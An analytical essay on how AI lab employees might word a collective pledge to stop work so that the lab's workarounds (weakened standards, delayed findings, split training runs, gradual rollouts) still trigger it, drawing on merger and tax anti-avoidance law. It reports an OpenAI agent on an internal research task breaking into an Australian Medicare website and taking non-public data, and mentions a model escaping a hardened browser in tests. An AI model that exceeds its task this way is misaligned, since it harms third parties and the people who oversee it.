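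Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, calls for a risk report every three to six months, covering the models Anthropic offers to the public "at the time of its publication". Each report must also describe noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last one, including temporary changes. If Anthropic relaxed its monitoring for six weeks and restored it before publication, it would have to disclose the lapse only if it considered it noteworthy.

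### Changing the standard first

Anthropic's policy is also the best-documented case of a lab changing its own line before reaching it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise.

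Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker.

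Anthropic (2026) mainly argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that governments had acted slowly and that it might be impossible for any company to meet the policy's higher safety levels alone. Anthropic considered defining those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy, so it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

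So Anthropic openly chose to change its pause commitment before it reached the line. This was more candid than keeping the old wording and quietly weakening its meaning, and it gave staff a chance to object while no model was at stake. But any employees who had promised to stop work if Anthropic broke the commitment would have lost that trigger on 24 February, when Anthropic removed the commitment.

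The date also fell in the week of the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which invites suspicion. Gizmodo thought it was possible, maybe even likely, that Anthropic had always intended to loosen its restrictions, and possible that it would have done so that week even without the ultimatum.

An earlier revision came much closer to a release. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, part of a package of safeguards for more dangerous models. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, but the new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

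Anthropic said that the weapons risks behind the standard involve large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It said these people would be more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that employees didn't add much to the risk because few of them could steal a model.

The eight-day gap could mean that Anthropic found its security would not meet the old standard, or that preparing a real model for release made it think harder about which thieves mattered. Employees could have helped determine which explanation was right, since an engineer can judge protection against insiders by considering how easily she could take the model herself. Once the standard no longer requires protection against insiders like her, that judgment doesn't show whether the company complies.

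A published change can still go unnoticed. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, saying the commitment added unnecessary complexity. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* did not report the change until about seven weeks later, after the release of Claude Opus 4. Obsolete then clarified that a marked-up PDF linked from Anthropic's version history did discuss the change, although the version history page itself did not highlight it.

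Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026, about one every five weeks, so staff who want to follow such changes have a lot to read. The policy also lets Anthropic publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so employees may get no advance notice. Frequent revision is reasonable in a fast-moving field, and many edits may be harmless.

### Putting off the finding

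If a red line depends on a lab's own finding, the date of that finding determines when the line is crossed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires stronger safeguards for a model whose hacking ability is "Critical". A model can qualify by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and developing ways to exploit them without human help.

GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical classification in stages. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before, after several days of evaluations. On 18 August OpenAI mentioned "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical on 1 September, and the rollout began on 3 September.

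Employees whose red line was a Critical classification would have had two days to act before the rollout, compared with 27 days if their line was "cannot rule out". The 1 September announcement also included OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the public never knew the model was officially Critical while the adequacy of its safeguards was still an open question.

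OpenAI had real testing to do between August and September. Astra had scored 100% on an existing test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Chrome. In expert-led assessments, Astra also escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

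OpenAI published its doubts within a day and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which counts against the idea that it was stalling. Anthropic also acted under uncertainty in 2025, when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model needed it. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards unless Anthropic had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold.

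Some duties in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy start only when the company determines something, so a company that wanted more time could take longer to decide. For example, Anthropic has 30 days to publish a discussion of an internal model after determining that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. If a model starts work on 1 March and Anthropic makes that determination on 15 April, the discussion is due by 15 May, 75 days after the model started.

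The difficulty of measuring risk can cause the same delay even if nobody wants it. Anthropic found that its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that risks were low, but the tests didn't show that risks were high either. It supported a laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out before such studies finished. If a study takes five months and a lab releases a model every two months, the findings on the first model arrive after the third has come out.

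### Telling people afterwards

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using documents that the Australian government released in November.

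| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the site offline | 89 |
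| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |

For most of the 84 days before the email, OpenAI is not known to have noticed the breach. It found the incident during a review of billions of agent runs. But at least 29 days passed between the security team's record and the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reported that he thought the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Companies often investigate before disclosing a security flaw, because an early announcement can help other attackers. The Australian agency's own head of information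 security wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent.

Six days after the email, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases affecting a third party fall into this group, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The six reports released with the framework did not appear to mention Medicare.

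The framework should still lead to faster disclosure than before. One of the six reports described an incident from October 2025, 11 months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI admitting that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report, or had added them to the system card for a new model. A system card describes a model's tests and risks when it launches, so anyone who relies on it for news of an incident may not hear about the problem until launch day.

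In the Medicare case, a government heard late about an accident, which differs from employees hearing late about a decision. OpenAI's security staff knew by August, and there is no public account of how many of their colleagues did. Two other OpenAI announcements are closer to what signatories would face. When OpenAI described its pause of internal access to its long-running model on 20 July, it had already restored limited access. It also restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August but didn't announce this until 1 September.

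The later employees learn of a training run, the more expensive it is for the lab to meet their demand to cancel it. A four-day delay matters little if the run lasts two months. In the earlier example, 200,000 chips needed about 65 days to finish a run. Cancelling it after four days would waste about 6% of the planned computation, while cancelling after 50 days would waste 77%.

The sample pledge would not have applied to the Medicare breach, because the breach happened during an internal evaluation. A lab can't hide a public launch from its staff, but it can more easily tell them late about facts behind the launch, such as the size of the training run.

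Suppose a lab releases a model in June and tells staff that training took 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP. In August, an engineer finds that the total left out some reinforcement learning, and by September the lab has confirmed that it was 1.2 × 10^27. If no evaluator had reported, the trigger was met in June, but 150 signatories could not have known. By September, customers have spent nearly three months building the model into their products.

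### Crossing by degrees

A lab can tell its staff about every step and still leave them unsure when it crossed the line. Anthropic gradually expanded access to its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the White House opposed, for security reasons, a plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Anthropic also announced an extension to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic had a good reason to add participants gradually, because the programme's purpose was defensive.

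Suppose signatories accept a trial with 50 organisations but not a general release. If the lab then expands the trial gradually, anyone who objects at 120 organisations will have to explain why 119 was acceptable. The same problem recurs at 200 and 500, and each increase is smaller than the general release the signatories originally feared.

The vote can therefore lag behind the release. Suppose a lab expands access in four monthly steps, and at each step 40 more signatories conclude that the model is deployed. The count is only 120 in the third month and doesn't reach 150 until the fourth, although 40 people believed from the start that the lab had crossed the line.

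Even that assumes nobody changes their mind. A signatory who kept working through the first three steps may find it awkward to say that the lab crossed the line months ago, especially if nothing bad has happened. If 15 of the first 40 come to accept the release, the final count is 145, and no stoppage follows. They could have good reason to change their minds, since several months of safe use is evidence about the model. They could also just have grown used to it, and an outsider who saw only the votes could not tell which.

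### A Thursday release and an early revision

Suppose the evaluator's report on a model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP is due at noon on Friday, and the lab releases the model at 10 p.m. on Thursday. It may have promised customers that date weeks ago, before the evaluator asked for two more days. The lab has triggered the pledge, because it deployed the model before the report. But the signatories need time to confer, and when they vote the following Wednesday, they have already read the report.

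If the evaluator reports that the safeguards meet the standard, the model will still have run for 14 hours without the required check. A 60-day stoppage can't change that and could only discourage the lab from doing the same thing again. Some signatories would think that worthwhile, but others would refuse to risk their jobs over 14 hours, and losing about 20 votes could be enough to prevent a stoppage.

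If the report is unfavourable, the signatories can demand that the lab withdraw the model, or limit access while engineers repair the safeguards. The signatories can help with those repairs, because they have promised to stop only capabilities work. But if the lab published the model's weights on Thursday, it can no longer withdraw the model.

The lab's research calendar also affects how much a stoppage delays its work. Suppose a 65-day training run for the next model starts on the same Wednesday, and people who have not signed can supervise it. When the signatories return after 60 days, the run has five days left. If they had stopped work while designing the run, they might have delayed it by the full 60 days. Labs often start training the next model around the time they release the last one, so managers could get this advantage without planning it.

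In the second case, the lab revises its published standard a week before the report is due. The old version required protection against theft by employees, and the new one does not. On Friday the evaluator truthfully reports that the safeguards meet the standard, and the lab releases the model the following Monday. Read literally, the pledge isn't triggered, so it doesn't oblige anyone to stop work.

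Signatories could argue that "the lab's published standard" means the standard in force when they signed. If 150 of them agreed, they could stop work once the lab released the model, and the stoppage might achieve more than it would in the Thursday case. The lab could restore the old wording within a day, but it might need months to build the missing protection. The signatories would then have to decide whether to return to work once the lab restored the wording or wait until it had built the protection.

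## Can a pledge be worded so that workarounds also trigger it?

Signatories can decide that a weakened standard doesn't count, since employees need no legal ground to refuse work. If a lab does what they feared without triggering the pledge as worded, they can still stop work. On this view, careful drafting is wasted effort, and signatories only have to agree on what they want to prevent.

That is correct for one person. A researcher considering resigning has to convince only herself, and nobody can tell her she has misread her own reasons. It is nearly as true for a small group. Astral Codex Ten argues that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk, and a dozen people can settle in one conversation whether a release violates the intent of their pledge.

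Under the sample pledge, though, nobody stops unless 150 people agree. Suppose a lab keeps to the pledge's wording, but 160 of the 200 signatories privately think it has defeated the pledge's purpose. Each of them has to guess whether 149 others think the same. If 11 of them hold back because they expect the vote to fail, it fails with 149. A clear text helps because every signatory knows that the others have read the same words. Managers who want to avoid a stoppage can also see from it what they must not do.

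### What somebody has to prove

Lawmakers and judges have long dealt with people who obey the words of a rule but defeat its purpose. Their methods differ mainly in what someone has to prove, and employees could prove some of these things much more easily than others.

Rule 801.90 is an explicit anti-avoidance rule in US merger law. If companies use a transaction or device "for the purpose of avoiding" advance notification, the authorities disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) document *§ 801.90* (2010) gives the example of an owner who sells twenty hardware stores through five contracts of $12 million each, on five successive days. Each contract is below the $50 million threshold, but the FTC would treat them as one sale of $60 million.

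Toshiba needed to sell its medical-equipment subsidiary to Canon by the end of March 2016, too soon to complete US merger review. Canon paid about $6 billion for one non-voting share and options on the voting shares. A newly created company bought the existing voting shares for $900 and held them until Canon had clearance to take over. Neither purchase by itself required notifying US regulators. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle the case in 2019.

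FTC staff said they ask whether the benefit of a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba may have had a legitimate need for money, but it got the money early only by delaying the filing. If companies choose a structure for an unrelated tax saving and happen to escape a filing, they have not used an avoidance device.

The agencies therefore have to show purpose, and in Toshiba's case they inferred it from the odd share classes and the early payment. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) calls enforcement "sporadic". The cases it reviews ended in settlements, so they reveal little about how a judge would apply the test.

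Signatories could similarly ask whether splitting a training run gained the lab anything besides a smaller total. Stopping at 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP to repair a fault would be a gain unrelated to the pledge, but without any such gain, the split looks like avoidance. The engineers who planned the run might know why it was split, but most of the 200 would not. Proof that managers had read the pledge would not prove avoidance either. In another deal, an FTC staff member found no avoidance even though the parties were "clearly aware" that their structure spared them a filing.

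Rule 801.90 also can't fill a gap in the law's definitions. A buyer who deliberately stays below the threshold does nothing wrong, because the purchase really is small. In December 2025, the chip company Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of a smaller rival, Groq, and hired many of its key employees. Such licences and hiring don't require notification. Two US senators suggested that Nvidia might have broken the rule. HSF Kramer, a corporate law firm, disagrees, partly because Groq stayed in business and could still license its technology to others, but US antitrust officials have voiced suspicion of such deals. Still, signatories who want a pledge to cover licensing deals would be safer mentioning them.

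#### Several steps or one?

US tax courts can treat a series of steps as a single transaction. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court's example of a taxpayer who travels from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax, in which case the court may ignore the stops. An IRS memo lists three alternative tests for combining steps this way. Applied to a pledge, each test would require different evidence about a training run.

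| Test | What the court asks | Evidence that two training runs were really one |
|---|---|---|
| End result | Did the parties intend the steps from the outset as parts of one transaction? | A plan or budget from before the first run that includes both |
| Mutual interdependence | Would the early steps have been fruitless without the later ones? | Records showing that the first model had no use on its own |
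| Binding commitment | Did a party have to take the later steps once it took the first? | A contract, signed before the first run, for a model that needs both |

Courts seldom use the binding-commitment test, and the other two are hard to meet if each step was optional. In the U.S. Tax Court's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, a buyer had options on three parcels of land and could exercise any of them separately, depending on how much funding Congress provided. The court refused to treat the purchases as one. Many split training runs would resemble those purchases, because a lab can look at the results of one stage before it pays for the next.

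Parties can dispute even where a series of transactions starts. In *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the lower court had examined the taxpayer's intent at the end of the series instead of at the outset. The taxpayer dated the outset to 2006 and 2007, and the government dated it to 2011. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) describes another case that depended on how to define the transaction. A divided court in that case applied a related doctrine that lets judges deny tax benefits to transactions without real economic substance.

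Employees would be in a worse position than the tax authority. US taxpayers generally have to prove that an assessment is wrong, and both sides can present documents to a judge. Employees who signed a pledge would have to make the case against their employer from whatever documents they happened to see. This is another reason for a pledge to just add up all of a model's training.

#### Six days in September 1928

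Employees could most easily borrow the approach in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Gregory, a taxpayer, owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another firm, and she wanted to sell those shares without paying the tax on a dividend. On 18 September 1928, she had a new company created, which received the shares three days later. On 24 September she dissolved it and took the shares, which she then sold for $133,333.33. Each step matched the statute's definition of a corporate reorganisation, which carried a lower tax.

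The court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, and it set her motive aside. It asked whether what she had done "was the thing which the statute intended". Because the company did no business and lasted only six days, the court found that nothing had been reorganised and that she owed the tax.

Signatories who followed this method would only have to show what the lab did and what their red line was meant to prevent. They may be able to see that 3,000 engineers use an unchecked model every day, whatever the managers intended. But the court could find the statute's purpose in its text, which referred to a plan of reorganisation, whereas the sample pledge doesn't state its purpose.

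#### Reasonable twice over

Under the UK's general anti-abuse rule (GAAR), in the *Finance Act 2013*, the tax authority, HMRC, must show that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement and that entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". This second condition is called the double reasonableness test, because a judge who considers a scheme unreasonable must still ask whether a reasonable person could think otherwise. Contrived steps count as evidence of abuse, but the taxpayer can cite an established practice that HMRC has accepted.

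Clifford Chance's *The draft GAAR* (2012) reports that the test's proposer called it a "pivotal safeguard" for taxpayers. The burden of proof, by contrast, would probably matter only in evenly balanced cases. A pledge with the same test would hardly ever lead to a stoppage. If 150 signatories condemned a release and 50 defended it, the 50 would be evidence that a reasonable colleague could accept the release.

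HMRC nevertheless has a strong record before the independent panel that advises on these cases. It had made nearly two dozen referrals by August 2022, and the panel had agreed with it in all but one, according to BKL's *Participator loans* (2022). The exception was a company's loan to its main shareholder, which the panel found contrary to the policy of the law but still a reasonable course of action (Pinsent Masons, 2022). The panel saw no "contrived or abnormal" steps, according to Tax Journal's *GAAR panel delivers first opinion in favour of taxpayer*.

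HMRC chooses which cases to refer, so it probably picks the worst. HMRC's commissioners also appoint the panel, according to *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*. Signatories could still copy the idea and ask three respected outsiders to publish an opinion within a few days. The opinion would not be binding, but all 200 signatories would have the same analysis when they voted, along with any memo from the lab's lawyers.

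### The sample pledge redrafted

The new version, like the old one, is invented.

> We want nobody to put a very capable model to work until someone outside the lab has checked its safeguards. We will stop capabilities work for 60 days if the lab deploys a covered model before an outside evaluator has reported that the safeguards on the version in use meet the standard. A report counts only if the evaluator says it saw everything it needed. We will stop only if three-quarters of the signatories still at the lab, and at least 100 people, judge that the lab has crossed this line. **The lab** means our employer and its affiliates. A partner's release counts as the lab's if the lab could have prevented it, by contract or informal understanding, or if the lab's staff did most of the work on the model. **Deploys** means letting outsiders use the model for real work, or letting staff do so for more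 than 30 days. Adding its code to software that trains other models counts from the first day. Tests do not count if people throw away the results, no more than 200 people take part in total, and the model stays on servers the lab controls. **A covered model** is one with more than 10^27 FLOP of training, or one with more than 10^26 FLOP that was trained on the outputs of a model above 10^27. We count every stage the model inherits, whoever ran it and however long ago, and the computation used to generate its training data and practice attempts. **The standard** is the lab's published standard as of 1 December 2026, and a later version replaces it only if three-quarters of us agree. We ask a named executive to certify the training total, the intended users and the evaluator's findings 14 days before the lab deploys a covered model, and to certify every quarter that the lab has not crossed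 the line. If the executive refuses, or a certificate is more than five working days late, we will treat that as a crossing.

Signatories can use the redraft's first sentence to interpret doubtful words, much as the court did in Gregory's case. The redraft has no general clause against avoidance, because signatories would then have to prove that avoidance was the purpose. The redraft's reference to informal understandings comes from the UK rule, which covers arrangements "whether or not legally enforceable".

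The three-quarters rule adjusts for turnover. If 20 signatories leave, the group needs 135 votes from the remaining 180. If each of them independently has a 0.8 probability of voting yes, the group has a 96% chance of reaching 135. Under the old fixed count of 150, the chance would be about 15%.

The certificate moves the burden of proof to the lab, which has the records. Signatories can easily tell whether a certificate has arrived, even if they cannot establish a training total. The lab never agreed to the pledge and does not have to provide a certificate, but its managers would know the consequences of not providing one. Advance notice also lets the group vote while managers can still postpone a release.

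### What still gets through

| Workaround | Does it trigger the new text? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paid preview for 50 customers | Yes | Outsiders use the model for real work |
| Six months as an internal research agent | Yes | The line applies after 30 days, or at the first use of its code in training software |
| Two training stages of 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP | Yes | They total 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 4 × 10^26 student of a 5 × 10^27 teacher | Yes | It is above the lower line for such students |
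| Partner's release, with 40 of 50 engineers from the lab | Yes | The lab's staff did most of the work |
| Standard weakened a week before the report | Yes, if the safeguards fall short of the old version | The December version still applies |
| Safeguards loosened for 30 customers after the report | Yes | The evaluator did not examine that version |
| Release the night before the report | Yes | The report must come first, and notice gives time to vote |
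| Same abilities from 9 × 10^26 FLOP | No | The total is below the line |
| Weaker model with more computation per request | No | Only training counts |
| Agents that attack another company during a test | No | The tests fall under the exception |
| Another company hires the team and licenses its code | No, unless the lab could have prevented the release | The team no longer works for the lab |
| False total on a certificate | Yes, but only once somebody discovers it | The signatories lack the true figure |

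The most important remaining gap is that a lab could stay under the line by training a smaller model that is just as capable. Signatories could lower the line on a fixed schedule. If they expected training methods to become twice as efficient every year, they could halve it annually, to 5 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 2.5 × 10^26 after two. A wrong forecast would make the line either too easy to avoid or so low that it covered harmless models. Signatories could instead use a clause based on expected performance, like the one in the early draft of SB 1047.

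The exception for tests would also have exempted the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack. Requiring a sandbox that outsiders have tried to break, as suggested earlier, would narrow the exception, but outsiders can miss a weakness too.

No wording can prevent a false certificate. But a manager who might otherwise have left a training total vague would have to put a wrong figure in writing, and the engineers who ran the machines could recognise that it was wrong.

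### The cost of a tighter text

A broader red line covers more innocent conduct. Suppose a lab runs 40 internal projects a year with covered models that are still awaiting a report. If each has a 3% chance of accidentally exceeding the 30-day limit, the chance of at least one accidental crossing is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70%. Signatories could vote not to act on such a crossing, but managers could cite that vote the next time the lab crosses the line.

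If a grace period gave the lab seven days to undo a mistake, and the lab managed it nine times out of ten, the yearly chance of a mistake triggering the pledge would fall to about 11%. But a lab could abuse the grace period by using an unchecked model for a week at a time, so signatories might allow only one grace period a year.

The new text also has more terms that managers could dispute, such as what "real work" is, or whether 26 of 50 engineers did "most of the work". A lab that trains on web pages has arguably trained on a very large model's outputs if customers used that model to write some of the pages. In the earlier calculation on doubt, four points, each 95% certain, made a yes vote about 81% likely. With seven such points, a yes vote is about 70% likely, and the chance of reaching 150 votes is below 7%. Each point would have to be about 97% certain to restore the original odds.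 A longer text therefore helps only if its terms are considerably clearer than the ones they replace.

Some employees would sign a two-sentence pledge but not a page of definitions. If only 120 signed, the minimum of 100 would apply, and if each signer had the same 0.8 probability of stopping work, the chance of a stoppage would be about 21%. A lower minimum would make a stoppage more likely, but each person who stopped would have fewer colleagues stopping with them.

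A lab acting in good faith could suffer too. A defensive programme like Project Glasswing would have to wait for an evaluator while software flaws went unfixed. On legal advice, an executive might refuse to sign a certificate because the compute figure had a wide margin of error. If 200 people know of a release two weeks ahead, competitors may find out. Macfarlanes' *The GAAR* (2012) made a similar complaint about the UK tax rule, arguing that a test based on reasonableness instead of artificiality risked "introducing considerable uncertainty into normal tax planning".

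Signatories could reduce that uncertainty by telling managers in advance which practices they accept, as HMRC can do for taxpayers. The signatories would have to keep this guidance up to date. FTC staff, for example, advised in 2003 that special dividends, one-off payments to shareholders, were never devices for avoiding a merger filing, but later withdrew the advice.

A lab that intends to comply might also gain credibility from the pledge. Astral Codex Ten points out that AI companies struggle to make credible promises because nobody inside can enforce them. Customers and rivals might give more weight to a safety commitment if 200 employees would react to a missing certificate.

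### Should part of the line stay private?

Managers can plan a training run to stop just short of a compute threshold only if they know where the threshold is. Suppose signatories publish the purpose of their pledge but reveal only that the threshold lies between 5 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. If managers consider every figure in that range equally likely, a run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP has an 80% chance of being over the threshold.

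But the lab can be sure of complying only by stopping at 5 × 10^26, and signatories who want it to stop there could publish that number. If they would tolerate 9 × 10^26, keeping the limit secret leads a cautious lab to give up training that nobody objects to, while a bolder one may take the risk and cross the line by accident.

A secret shared by 200 people is also unlikely to last. If each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. Three trustees with the same risk would have about a 3% chance of a leak. The trustees could publish a hash, a short code computed from the text, so that anyone could later check that the wording had not changed. But the other 197 signatories would be promising to risk their jobs over a number they had not seen. When the trustees announced a crossing, managers could fairly object that nobody had warned them.

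Secrecy also makes it harder for a large group of signatories to count on one another, because they no longer know that everyone has read the same text and had time to object to it. If they first see part of it on the day of the vote, they will be arguing about what it means just when they need to act.

The case for keeping signatories' names and their methods of checking private is stronger, because neither changes what the lab has to do to comply. Managers who knew the names could move those people off a sensitive project, and if they knew which logs the signatories compared, they could clean up those logs first. Both are hard to keep private, though. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies look at how often each employee opened a leaked document, and the autumn dismissals at OpenAI show that private messages can come under scrutiny too.

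Publishing a pledge's purpose alongside its detailed terms creates some of the uncertainty that a secret line would. A manager who finds a gap in the definitions cannot be sure that three-quarters of the signatories will accept a workaround that uses it, because they have publicly stated what they want to prevent. Unlike a hidden number, a stated purpose also gives an honest manager something to follow in cases the definitions don't cover.
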